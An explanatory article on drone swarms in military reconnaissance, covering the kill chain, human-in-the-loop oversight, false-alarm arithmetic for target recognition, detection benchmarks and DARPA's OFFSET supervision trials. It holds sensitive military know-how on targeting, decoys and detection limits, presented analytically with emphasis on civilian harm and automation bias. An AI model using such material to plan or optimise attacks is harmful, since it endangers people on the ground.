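# Drone Swarms in Military Reconnaissance and Targeting, and the Oversight of Their Use

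## What a drone swarm is and how reconnaissance leads to an attack

A drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide a task among themselves, so that one person directs the group instead of flying each aircraft. In *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) called reconnaissance, the collecting of information about an area and the forces in it, one of the most anticipated near-term applications, though they knew of no military swarm in operational use at the time. Since then, Ukrainian units have reportedly used swarm software in combat more than 100 times, with three to eight drones at a time, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Cipher Brief, a national security news site.

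A rough test of whether a group of drones is a swarm, whatever its size, is whether one drone's findings change another's course without a pilot relaying them. Two large groups did not meet this test. In June 2025 Ukraine sent 117 quadcopters against Russian bomber bases, but Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* recounts that remote operators piloted them, with onboard software taking over if the signal failed. At the 2018 Winter Olympics, an outside computer commanded each of the 1,218 drones in a light show.

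Specialists disagree about what counts as a drone swarm. The US Government Accountability Office's *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023) includes any three or more drones that carry out a mission together with limited human attention, even on preset flight paths. *Defining the Swarm* (2022), from JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated air power centre, proposes an even looser definition based on visible coordinated behaviour, because a defender watching the aircraft cannot tell what connects them. Bates and Quick's *Drones Aren’t Swarming Yet* (2025) is stricter. It requires that a swarm have no central point whose loss would stop it, which excludes a hundred drones under one operator and any group that follows a leader. (Bates runs a company that licenses software for this kind of system, but the engineering point holds regardless.) This strict definition is too narrow for judging oversight, because one person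 responsible for a hundred aircraft has the same trouble checking what they report whether or not a central computer is steering them.

### A search for one gun

Suppose a commander believes that an enemy crew has hidden a howitzer in farmland. An operator marks the area on a map, sets a time limit and the kind of object to look for, and launches a group of unarmed quadcopters. The group splits the fields into strips. When one quadcopter's battery runs low, a nearby one takes over its unfinished strip. Target recognition software, which labels objects in images with their probable class, flags a long shape under netting beside a barn. Another quadcopter views the shape from the far side, and the operator receives a picture, a position and the label "howitzer".

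The operator's orders in this scene concern the group and the ground it covers. Planners had to get used to this approach when the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones. They asked for a flight plan for each drone, but the drones worked out their paths in the air. According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, the planners therefore had to learn to think "you need a box" instead. The box is a form of human control because it limits where and for how long the group can act, but it doesn't specify what the drones do inside it.

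### Three ways to coordinate the group

In the simplest arrangement, a central computer on the ground sends every quadcopter its instructions. The operator can see and change everything as long as the radio works. If the link fails, the drones can no longer receive instructions or report back, and what they do next depends on the fallback their designers loaded beforehand.

The operator sends an order to a lead drone, which coordinates the group from the air by assigning tasks to the other drones. If the link to the ground is lost, the group can keep searching on the last order the leader received, but the operator can no longer watch the search or call it off. If the group loses its leader, another drone with the necessary equipment can take over, for example the one with the lowest tail number.

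A swarm that follows local rules has no leader. Each drone adjusts its course to its neighbours and to what its own sensors detect. The usual model is a 1987 computer simulation of flocking birds by the graphics researcher Craig Reynolds, in which every simulated bird, or "boid", follows three rules: stay near the others, avoid hitting them and match their speed. A search group needs further rules, such as moving away from ground that a neighbour has covered. The group can keep going after losing any single drone, and without the operator, but the operator may be unable to predict which drone will do what. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a partial remedy, in which each drone carries a library of programmed behaviours and the human picks one. This makes the group more predictable until it meets a situation that nobody programmed for. It also does not guarantee a good result. Verbruggen (2021),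 in *Drone swarms*, reports a December 2020 test in the US Golden Horde programme in which two weapons used a library of this sort and the wrong target was hit.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli ranked several such designs and found none that was at once the most resilient, the most predictable and the easiest for a human to influence. The rankings are their own judgement, based on literature and interviews rather than measurements. But the basic conflict is hard to avoid, because an operator can more easily lose control of a group that copes well without one.

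The effect of a broken link depends on what the drones can do. For the unarmed quadcopters over the farmland, it mostly causes delay. The picture of the barn arrives late, and by then the howitzer may have moved. If the drones carry weapons, or can pass a position directly to an armed machine, a broken link can leave no one able to stop an attack.

### The kill chain

The sequence from finding an object to attacking it and checking the result is called the kill chain. Its standard American wording grew out of a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then Air Force chief of staff, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) records. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* sets out the six steps for targets that turn up too late for the day's plan. Applied to the howitzer, they look roughly like this:

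| Step | In the farmland search | Who has traditionally done it | What kind of act it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Software flags a shape beside the barn | Scouts, sensor crews and image analysts | Reconnaissance |
| Fix | A closer look confirms a howitzer and its exact position | Analysts and operations staff | Reconnaissance, leading to nomination |
| Track | A quadcopter keeps the gun in view | Sensor crews | Reconnaissance |
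| Target | Staff check the surroundings and the rules, choose a weapon and seek approval | Operations staff and legal advisers; a commander or delegate approves | Selection |
| Engage | Artillery or an aircraft fires | The weapon's crew, on orders | Engagement |
| Assess | A quadcopter photographs the damage | Analysts | Reconnaissance |

Target nomination means proposing a detected object as a candidate for attack, before anyone has decided to attack it. Target selection is the decision to attack a particular object, person or group, and engagement is the use of force that follows. Reconnaissance becomes nomination when the report changes from "there is something by the barn" to "consider attacking it". In practice the boundary is blurry. The Air Force uses "nominated" at the end of the find step to mean only that an object deserves a closer look, and someone further down the chain could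 easily think it means more than that.

The software's label is also only a partial identification. U.S. Air Force doctrine distinguishes three levels of identification: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of thing it is; and, where possible, intent. The label "howitzer" gives only the type, not whose howitzer it is or whether a family is sheltering in the barn.

Many people contribute to a military decision, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli point out that a specialist who nominates one target and disregards others shapes the list from which the commander chooses. A swarm with recognition software does some of that sorting much earlier, so the commander still formally selects the target, but from a list that software helped draw up. If the swarm reports the barn and passes over a tree line two fields away, the tree line may never come up for discussion.

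A swarm can shorten the find, fix and track steps. The target step includes checks for civilian harm, protected sites and the rules on using force. It can be the longest of the six, and more cameras do not by themselves shorten it. Staff can run some of these checks in parallel with the earlier steps, and Air Force doctrine encourages this because a fleeting target may leave only minutes to act. But if a swarm finds possible targets faster than people can examine them, those people come under pressure during the target step, when the selection is made.

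The steps can also overlap. When the aircraft that detects a target is armed, the doctrine allows for finding and fixing at nearly the same moment, and for targeting and engaging without a lengthy approval process. Joey Gagnard, a former US Army chief warrant officer, expects swarms to go further. Gagnard described to The Cipher Brief a group in which some drones scout and hand over to others that strike, all acting at once and making their own decisions. If this forecast came true, there would be no obvious pause between nomination and engagement for a person to intervene.

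### In the loop and on the loop

A human is *in the loop* if they must approve each attack, and *on the loop* if the system proceeds unless they stop it. Some writers add a third term, *out of the loop*. *Achtung-Swarm!* (Bolen, 2025), a US Army major's proposal for large drone formations, uses it for a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Autonomous weapon systems are commonly described the same way.

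People use the labels loosely, and using them consistently would help only to a limited extent. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, uses "man-in-the-loop" for swarms that a human supervises without controlling every action, which sounds much more like "on the loop".

An officer's chance of catching a mistake before approving an attack depends on the information and time available. One officer might get a cropped still image, the word "howitzer" and twenty seconds, with more nominations waiting. Another might get video from two sides, a map of nearby houses and friendly troops, and ten minutes. Both are in the loop because they must approve every attack, but if the "howitzer" is actually farm machinery, only the second has much chance of noticing. A supervisor *on* the loop, with good video and fifteen minutes to call off the attack, might well catch more mistakes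 than the first officer. The first officer is also exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. More capable drones may make this worse. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that when a group needs little attention for long periods, its operator can lose track of the situation and grow complacent.

The labels also leave out decisions that people made earlier. Bolen writes that in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijani commanders marked out zones where reconnaissance aircraft, satellites and hidden teams identified targets for drones and artillery, and where armed drones could attack with no human in the loop. It is unclear how much of the targeting was autonomous. Verbruggen, writing soon after the war, described its drone formations as pre-programmed or remotely controlled. If Bolen is right, the last human decision about some of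 those attacks was to mark out a zone, before anyone knew what would be inside it.

### What armies gain and what they risk

There is a strong case for using swarms in reconnaissance. If enemy fire brings down a quadcopter over the farmland, the force loses equipment, whereas a scout on foot might have died there. Many drones can search at the same time, look at one object from several directions and carry on after losing a few. They also provide more recent pictures than a single aircraft that has to circle back. Bolen summarises a war game by the research organisation RAND in which 500 drones spread over 10,000 square kilometres of the Taiwan Strait shared what they saw and guided missiles that other forces fired. In the game, the defenders destroyed more than 70 per cent of the invading fleet. The drones flew high over open water, however, and the game's designers conceded that jamming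 would work better against drones flying low or over land.

Better information could protect civilians too. A drone that watches the barn for another ten minutes may see the family inside. That helps only if the pictures reach the person who approves the attack and that person has time to look at them.

Verbruggen doubts that one operator can keep track of many drones at once, or that there will always be enough radio capacity for the drones to communicate with each other and the operator. Drones that react to one another may also behave in unexpected ways. In 2023, GAO found that even tracking the positions of several drones outside controlled settings remained a significant challenge. A wider search also gives recognition software more chances to wrongly mark an object as a target.

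### The unarmed drone and the rules

International debate has paid less attention to this part of the chain than to the attack at its end. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, policy talks on military AI focused on autonomous weapons for most of the past decade and only began to cover other uses, such as targeting and intelligence analysis, in 2023. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace organisation, still complained in its *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* that the talks did not sufficiently address AI in decisions about the use of force.

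A rule for weapons that select and engage targets does not, as worded, cover the quadcopters over the farmland, because they carry no weapons. Yet their report may determine which barn the artillery hits. Researchers have started to consider the two kinds of system together. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares them directly, and *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) distinguishes between software that processes intelligence, software that nominates targets, and AI inside a weapon.

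Those distinctions are useful for analysis, but a single drone may move between the categories. Similar aircraft can carry a camera or an explosive, and in designs that rely on a library of behaviours, a drone that finds what it was looking for may switch from searching to tracking, or even to targeting. Whatever the drone's role, the general law on attacks applies to whoever orders the artillery to fire. It requires that person to do everything feasible to verify the target, and in the farmland search, most of the information available for doing so comes from the swarm.

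## A worked example of a swarm's search and its false alarms

A false alarm is an object that recognition software wrongly marks as a target. Even good software produces many false alarms when it searches a large area with few targets, and a second drone running the same software will often repeat them. The search described here is invented, and its numbers are illustrative.

Suppose the commander in the farmland now wants to find every enemy gun position in the district, not just one howitzer. The quadcopters photograph 10,000 objects of roughly the right size, including cars, trailers, sheds and stacks of pipe. Twenty are real gun positions. One of the other 9,980 is a grain auger, a long steel tube on wheels that farmers use to load grain into a silo. It is parked beside a barn with a tarpaulin over one end.

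### How a grain auger becomes a howitzer

Errors can start with the picture. If each pixel covers 25 centimetres of ground, an eight-metre auger is only 32 pixels long. A wider view lets the group cover the fields faster but leaves fewer pixels for each object. Haze and the tarpaulin hide more detail, and later steps can't recover what the camera didn't capture.

The recognition software draws a box around the shape by the barn, labels it "howitzer" and adds a confidence score of 0.8. The score mostly reflects how closely the shape resembles the howitzers in the training images. It can be read as an 80 per cent chance of a howitzer only if someone has compared scores with results in similar terrain. If the developers never collected pictures of augers, the software has little basis for telling them from howitzers.

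The software then calculates the object's position from the drone's estimated position, the direction of the camera and the height of the ground. An error in any of these shifts the result. If the camera's direction is off by one degree, an object 500 metres away appears about nine metres from its true position.

In a swarm, position errors can also spread from one drone to another. *Localization-Uncertainty-Aware UAV Swarm Search for GNSS-Denied Maritime Surveillance* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 14 drones searching a stretch of sea without satellite navigation. Other drones hovering near the coast had known positions. Those farther out worked out their positions by measuring the distance to neighbours whose own positions were already uncertain, so errors built up along the chain. The position estimates of two neighbours could also agree but both be wrong, because both relied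 on the same third drone. Counting such shared information twice, which engineers call "data incest", leads the software to report too small a margin of error.

Yang and colleagues' method gives little or no weight to measurements whose errors might be shared. A more conventional method that used every measurement was slightly more accurate on average (0.41 metres of error against 0.45), but the true error exceeded its tightest stated margin 18 times in roughly 30,000 estimates, compared with none for Yang and colleagues' method. The simulation is therefore better evidence that the problem exists than that it is large. Delay mattered more, because in a more realistic flight simulation, messages that arrived 200 milliseconds late raised the typical error from 0.61 to 3.35 metres. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers five metres in that time, so its neighbours were relying on a position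 it had already left. All these figures concern the drones' own positions, and any error in locating the auger would add to them.

A three-metre error hardly matters for finding a barn, but it can matter when the coordination software merges reports, because the software has to determine whether two reports describe one object or two. If a howitzer and a tractor stand closer together than the margin of error, the software may merge them into one object, with the label of the first and the position of the second. It may also list the auger twice. If three drones photograph the auger, the merged entry may read "three sightings", which an officer could easily mistake for three independent confirmations.

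Meanwhile the information is getting older, a problem that some research on locating targets leaves out. *Rigidity-Based Multi-UAV Trajectory Optimization for Rapid Cooperative Emergency Target Localization* (2026) describes drones that jointly locate the source of an emergency radio signal, assuming the source stays still. The method is meant to meet a US standard for emergency calls, which requires a position accurate to within 50 metres in 80 per cent of cases. The assumption is reasonable for an injured caller, but a truck at 30 kilometres an hour covers 50 metres in six seconds. If the target can move, a delay of a few minutes causes a larger position error than anything else in this search.

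When the coordination software nominates the auger as a target, the officer may see a small picture, a map position and the words "howitzer, three sightings, high confidence". The officer needs to know how many pixels the first picture contained, how far apart the three viewpoints were and how old the latest sighting is, but the entry includes these details only if the designers decided to show them.

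### Eighteen right, a hundred wrong

Suppose the software finds 90 per cent of the real gun positions and wrongly marks only 1 per cent of everything else. It marks 18 of the 20 real positions. It also marks 1 per cent of the other 9,980 objects, which is about 100. Of the 118 marks on the officer's list, 18 are right:

18 ÷ (18 + 100) ≈ 15 per cent

This result surprises most people at first, because the software sounds much more accurate. It does sort 99 per cent of the 10,000 objects correctly, but nearly all of those are objects it rightly ignores, which the officer never sees. The officer sees only the objects it marks, and 85 per cent of those marks are wrong.

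This happens because real targets are scarce. If the same software searched an area where 200 of the 10,000 objects were gun positions, it would make 180 correct marks and 98 false ones, so about 65 per cent would be right. A supplier's report that 65 per cent of a product's marks were right in a trial is therefore a poor guide to a search elsewhere, unless the share of real targets is similar. That share is hard to know in advance, since the purpose of the search is to find the targets.

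Whoever sets the software's threshold, the confidence score above which it reports an object, can trade one kind of error for the other. A stricter threshold might halve the false alarms to 0.5 per cent but find only 70 per cent of the real positions. The list would then hold 14 correct marks and 50 false ones, so about 22 per cent would be right, and six guns would be missed instead of two. Missing a gun may be the worse mistake for a reconnaissance unit deciding where to send another drone, while a false alarm may be worse for an officer choosing what to attack. A threshold that suits the search can therefore be wrong for nominating targets, even though both use the same marks.

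### A second look

One way to remove false alarms is to send another drone past each of the 118 marked objects and keep only those that the software marks again. Suppose the second look has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent. About 16 of the 18 real positions, or 90 per cent, would remain, along with one of the 100 false alarms, so about 94 per cent of the remaining marks would be correct.

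Now suppose that half of the false alarms come from objects, such as the auger, that look like howitzers every time. All 50 of these survive the second look, together with perhaps one of the other 50. The list now contains the same 16 real positions and about 50 false alarms, so only 24 per cent of the marks are right.

| Illustrative search | Real positions on the list | False alarms on the list | Share of marks that are right | Checking time at 20 seconds a mark |
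|---|---|---|---|---|
| One look | 18 | 100 | 15% | 39 minutes |
| Two looks, independent errors | 16 | 1 | 94% | 6 minutes |
| Two looks, half the false alarms repeat | 16 | 50 | 24% | 22 minutes |

The results differ because a second mark is much stronger evidence when errors are independent. A real gun is then 90 times as likely as a false alarm to get a second mark (90 per cent against 1 per cent). When half the false alarms repeat, a false alarm has roughly a 50 per cent chance of a second mark, so a real gun is only about 1.8 times as likely to get one. Further looks of the same kind don't help. After a third, the 50 repeating false alarms are still on the list, but another real position or two has dropped off, and the share of correct marks falls slightly, to about 23 per cent. Real guns may also look alike every time, but even if all 18 stayed on the list after every look, only about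 26 per cent of the marks would be right.

Drones in one swarm are likely to make the same mistakes if they carry copies of the same model. Two copies given nearly the same picture return nearly the same answer, so the second adds little information. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) makes the general point that similar models may make similar errors on the same input, and it also covers models that developers adapted from a common base.

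The available measurements come from language models, not image software, so they support the principle but don't provide figures for drones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions that two models both answered wrongly. On one set of questions, the models chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance. On another set, they did so 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same developer agreed more often on their errors, and so did more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested majority voting among 15 models. The majority was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

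A second look is more useful when it comes from a different angle, sensor or analyst. A picture from the far side of the barn may show the auger's hopper. A thermal camera might show that the tube is cold, and an analyst who grew up on a farm might recognise the machine at once. Three sightings from three directions, by two kinds of sensor, deserve more weight than three frames from drones flying in a line, but an officer who is told only the number of sightings can't tell which kind they were.

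An enemy can also create persistent false alarms on purpose. *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Russian forces have put mannequins in trenches. Defense Express's *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* describes dummy weapons in plain view near real equipment that is much better hidden. This exploits both kinds of error, since the software marks the dummy and misses the weapon. Even a different kind of sensor isn't a sure check. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls that a first task in a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, was to make a fake radio call for Russian listeners. A dummy gun with matching radio traffic could deceive both a camera and a radio receiver.

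### Thirty-nine minutes of checking

Someone has to check the marks. At 20 seconds each, 118 marks take one person about 39 minutes, without breaks or second looks. Marks wait about 20 minutes on average, long enough for a truck moving at 30 kilometres an hour to travel ten kilometres.

The entries for real guns are the most likely to go out of date, because gun crews move to avoid return fire while the auger stays where it is. If half of the 18 real guns left during the 39 minutes, only nine of the 118 entries would still point to a gun, or fewer than 8 per cent. The list becomes less accurate as the officer works through it, and the recognition software doesn't cause this decline.

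Faster software doesn't solve this. UNITED24 Media, an outlet with links to the Ukrainian government, advertises detection of Russian hardware in 2.2 seconds in *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* That figure measures speed, not accuracy, and if people still need 20 seconds to review each mark, quicker detection only fills the queue sooner. Three reviewers could finish in about 13 minutes. One reviewer who spent five seconds on each mark could finish in ten, but that may not be long enough to notice a hopper. Sorting the list by confidence would move many real guns toward the top, along with the auger.

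The mix of true and false marks probably also affects the reviewer. After one look, a reviewer who rejected every mark would be right 85 per cent of the time, and might come to dismiss real guns out of habit. After two looks with independent errors, a reviewer who approved every mark would be right 94 per cent of the time, and the one false alarm in 17 would be easy to approve by mistake. The second list is much better, but it also carries the greater risk of automation bias. Finding out how people respond to such lists would take experiments with human reviewers.

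Information about civilians also becomes outdated. A picture of an empty farmyard shows only that nobody was visible when it was taken. If a family drives in ten minutes later, the gun's recorded position may still be correct while the picture of its surroundings is dangerously out of date. Anyone with a legal duty to verify the target would want a fresh look just before the attack, even if the target was labelled correctly on the first pass.

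### How well the software does in tests

The rates in the illustrative search, 90 per cent found and 1 per cent wrongly marked, are assumptions. Published tests mostly use other measures. *Precision* is the share of marks that are right, and *recall* is the share of real objects that the software finds. *Average precision* combines the two across a range of thresholds, and researchers average it over classes of object to get *mean average precision*, or mAP, which runs from 0 to 100. mAP also depends on how closely the software's boxes fit the objects, so a score of 50 does not mean that half the marks are right.

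Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) reported precision and recall in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*. They used KIIT-MiTA, a collection of 1,700 drone images labelled with seven classes, such as tank, artillery and soldier. They made four altered versions of the images, using filters that imitated greyscale, thermal and night-vision cameras, and light fog with blur, and trained a separate model on each. Precision ranged from 62 to 75 per cent and recall from 56 to 67 per cent, and both were lowest with fog and blur. Real fog or a real thermal camera might have produced quite different results, and a drone in the field wouldn't necessarily carry a model trained for that day's weather.

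Their much higher precision isn't comparable with the 15 per cent in the farmland, because the 1,700 images hold more than 4,100 labelled objects, over two per picture, while only one object in 500 in the farmland is a gun. The recall is easier to apply to the farmland. If the software found 60 per cent of the guns instead of 90, with the same rate of false alarms, the search would find 12 of the 20 guns and about 11 per cent of the marks would be right.

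Small objects are hard to detect from the air. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available models on STORE, a European military dataset that is closed to the public, so no developer could have trained on it by accident. The best average precision on the aerial images was 27.1, even with a lenient rule for how well the boxes had to fit. Under a stricter rule, no model reached 10 on small aerial objects, defined as those with an area under 32 by 32 pixels, which would include the auger. The models had seen no military training images, and some lost points because their boxes left out a vehicle's gun barrel, which an operator might not care about. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what a well-funded army can achieve, but they are a good reason not to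 use a general-purpose model in war without adapting it first.

Camouflage lowers a detection model's scores even when the vehicle is plainly visible. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a model to tell apart 15 types of military vehicle, using pictures without camouflage. On seven of those types, it scored 86.6 mAP without camouflage and 56.8 with it. Using an image generator to add camouflage to some of the training pictures raised its score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9. Most of the test pictures were close-ups taken from the ground, and the main difficulty was naming the type of vehicle, which is harder when netting covers its distinguishing features. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would find a hidden vehicle from above.

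The effect of retraining suggests that some disguises won't work for long. Russian crews have painted trucks in bold stripes that may hide them from Ukrainian drones, but Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* cites AI experts who say any vivid pattern will work only briefly. Still, a model is out of date from the day the enemy changes its paint until someone collects new pictures.

Unfamiliar surroundings can reduce detection accuracy as much as camouflage does. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained a model to find vehicles in infrared drone images from three collections. Its mean average precision (mAP) was 63.3 on new images from the same collections, 50.8 on a similar collection it had not been trained on, and 25.6 on a very different one. The images in the last collection were taken from much lower flights,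 so the drop reflects a change of viewpoint as well as terrain. Adding real training images from the two new collections raised the scores to 67.5 and 52.3. Training on artificial infrared images, made from ordinary colour pictures of the new places, recovered part of the loss. An army can therefore prepare its software better if it can photograph an area beforehand, but it may not be able to do that over enemy-held ground.

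*Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) notes that fog blurs or hides an object's features and lowers accuracy, and describes detection from drones in such conditions as underexplored. Researchers now have HazyDet, a collection of real and simulated hazy drone images with 383,000 labelled objects. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), the method that HazyDet's creators proposed beat its closest competitor by only 1.5 points on real haze.

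The tests above give little evidence of what software does when there is nothing to find. Developers of software for finding camouflaged objects usually train and test it on pictures that all contain one. In *Is There Really a Camouflaged Object?*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) showed such models pictures without any. Two of the models reported a camouflaged object in about 95 per cent of the empty scenes and in every picture of an ordinary, uncamouflaged object. The researchers then retrained five existing models, and trained a new one of their own, on pictures that included empty scenes. False alarms fell to between 5 and 18 per cent on empty scenes and between 9 and 32 per cent on ordinary objects.

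These rates can't simply replace the 1 per cent assumed for the farmland, because they are per picture, not per object, and the pictures included many animals and didn't come from drones. Still, they suggest that 1 per cent may be too low. At 5 per cent, the illustrative search would produce 499 false alarms and 18 correct marks, so fewer than 4 per cent of the marks would be right.

Private models may do better than all of these. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence will use 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war in Ukraine to train AI for drones. Training on that scale could close much of the gap in unfamiliar conditions, but outsiders cannot confirm this without published test results, including results on scenes with no targets.

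### Recognising a vehicle and judging a person

A howitzer has a barrel, wheels or tracks, and a fixed shape. An expert can correctly identify the type from a clear picture, so developers can collect thousands of accurately labelled examples. Camouflage and distance make identification harder, but the features that distinguish a howitzer are in principle visible.

A person's status often can't be determined from an image. A man carrying a long object across a field may be a fighter with a rifle or a farmer with a spade. Even a clear view of a rifle may not be enough, because some civilians carry guns for protection. Whether someone is fighting depends on what they are doing, for whom and in what circumstances, and much of that isn't visible in the image. Status can also change within seconds. A soldier who drops a weapon and raises both hands is still the same figure in the same uniform,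 but is now surrendering, so an attack would be unlawful. A wounded soldier lying still may look like one taking cover.

This also makes the training data unreliable. The people who label the pictures usually have nothing else to go on, so they can't record what a picture doesn't show. KIIT-MiTA has a class for soldiers but none for civilians or people who are surrendering, so a score on it can't show whether software would tell them apart. Liezenga and colleagues put all people into one class, "person", and cars and tanks into another, "vehicle", and accepted that a human operator would still have to judge the threat. Their models did best at finding people who filled a large part of the picture. Finding a person is thus among the easier tasks for such software, at least at close range, but it doesn't establish whether that person is a soldier, a civilian or someone surrendering.

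Higher-resolution images and more training data may narrow the gap for vehicles, but for people they help only where the evidence is visible. Video can show raised hands that were not visible in a still image, and watching for longer can show that the man with the spade is digging a drain, but each mark in the illustrative search gets only 20 seconds.

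## DARPA's urban swarm trials and the tests of human supervision

HART, the Heterogeneous Aerial Reconnaissance Team, was an American programme of the 2000s intended to free soldiers from flying reconnaissance drones. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded it, and the arms company Northrop Grumman led the work. A soldier asked for surveillance of an area, and software chose the aircraft, planned their routes, kept them from colliding and pointed the cameras. The software also alerted a person to activity it classed as suspicious. In a concept video for the programme, it raised an alert when people got into a van. Getting into a van is almost never of military interest, so even this early design let software decide, on weak evidence, whom a soldier should look at.

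The Perdix swarm had no lead drone, and its planners had to learn to assign it an area instead of flight plans. Each drone weighed 290 grams and could fly for about 20 minutes. In October 2016, three fighter jets released 103 of them over China Lake in California. The drones adjusted to changes in the size of the group and worked out together whether they had finished a task. The trials showed that the drones could survive release at Mach 0.6 and in temperatures of minus 10 degrees Celsius, but gave little indication of whether one person could interpret the images from 103 cameras.

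### A swarm for city blocks

DARPA's OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) program, which ran from 2017 to 2021, addressed the problem of how a single person could command a swarm. Its aim was for small infantry units to use large teams of air and ground robots, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports that the program planned to use up to 250 robots in an urban area. Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman each led a team that built a complete system, and other groups contributed tactics, autonomy software and methods of control. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) records that field experiments took place about every six months, mostly outdoors at military training ranges.

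*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023), written by members of the Raytheon team, gives the most detailed account of the human side of the trials. The team used small commercial robots that cost roughly $750 to $3,900 each. At the FX-3 experiment, it fielded up to 55 drones and 30 ground vehicles. At the last experiment, FX-6, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021, it had up to 139 drones and 44 ground vehicles, plus as many as 100 simulated vehicles that responded to commands in the same way.

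The missions took place in a mock town and had three phases. Robots first searched the outsides of buildings for clues, then narrowed down the location of a "high-value target", and finally went to secure it. Printed square codes stood in for people, explosives and documents. Some codes came with a Bluetooth beacon so that a simulated enemy and a robot could disable each other.

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, with icons for the robots and what they had found. Each mission started from a plan that the team had written and rehearsed in simulation, and the commander released it one stage at a time. After that, the commander gave orders called tactics, such as one to survey a particular building. The commander could choose individual robots or a group, or leave the choice to a central program called the dispatcher, which picked suitable robots nearby.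 The robots found their own routes, and a fresh drone could take over from one with a low battery.

Another group's method, tried at FX-3, needed even less instruction. In *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), the user marks areas of interest on a tablet, and the robots spread out over the ground, spending more time in the marked areas. The user doesn't need to watch them constantly. The researchers still planned to test how much mental effort this would save.

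### Radio faults, wind and old positions

Brown (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, calls the goal of launching 250 vehicles from a limited space "a daunting challenge", because the swarm grew with each experiment and the space for each vehicle didn't necessarily grow with it. Vehicles blocked each other's paths. They usually resolved this themselves, but when they didn't, the commander had to move them.

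The radio network caused worse trouble. On 17 November, it needed repeated restarts over the first hour and a half, and each time the team also had to restart every robot. Gusts reached 28 miles an hour that day, and when the drones launched, those of one older model began falling out of the sky. In another episode, the position reports reaching the headset were at least half a minute old. "We were flying blind," one commander told Adams and colleagues, but the team kept giving orders.

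The dispatcher also assigned real and simulated vehicles to the same jobs without distinguishing between them. At one point the commander had to select simulated drones by hand, knowing that a mistake could launch a real one near the safety crew. The commander had the final say over each launch, but exercising it safely meant checking the automation's choices one vehicle at a time.

The swarm's trouble sending live video may be its most important failure for the oversight of attacks, though the paper gives it only a few lines. In earlier experiments, the team found live video of little use to the commander outdoors because the pictures were poor, radio capacity was limited and vehicles kept losing contact. Inside buildings there was no link at all. An officer who wanted to check a label against live video couldn't have relied on this swarm to provide it.

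### Two commanders and a chest strap

At Fort Campbell, Adams and colleagues measured the commander's workload. Both subjects had helped develop the system and used its interface for several hours a week. The data came from 12 shifts. Because of rain, four of these were held in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Every five seconds, software turned these readings into a workload score out of 100, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commander to rate workload, stress and fatigue.

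The average workload score was about 47. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 per cent) were in the overload range. The longest stretch of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, during the radio failures of 17 November. Adams and colleagues plainly answer yes to the question in their title.

The overall figure hides large differences between shifts. The percentages below come from the paper's own counts.

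| Shift in November 2021 | Commander | Robots available | Estimates in overload | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 15:00 | First | 26 simulated | 9.5% | Indoors |
| 13th, 14:30 | First | 74 physical, 20 simulated | 2.2% | Integrating other groups' technology |
| 16th, 10:00 | Second | 91 physical, later also 30 simulated | 7.7% | Visitors watching for the first 35 minutes |
| 17th, 12:00 | Second | Up to 118 physical or 125 simulated | 6.1% | High wind and radio failures |
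| 17th, 14:00 | First | 31 physical | 0% | Town shared with the other company's team |
| 18th, 13:30 | First (measured) and second | 140 physical, 50 simulated | 0% | Two commanders dividing the area |

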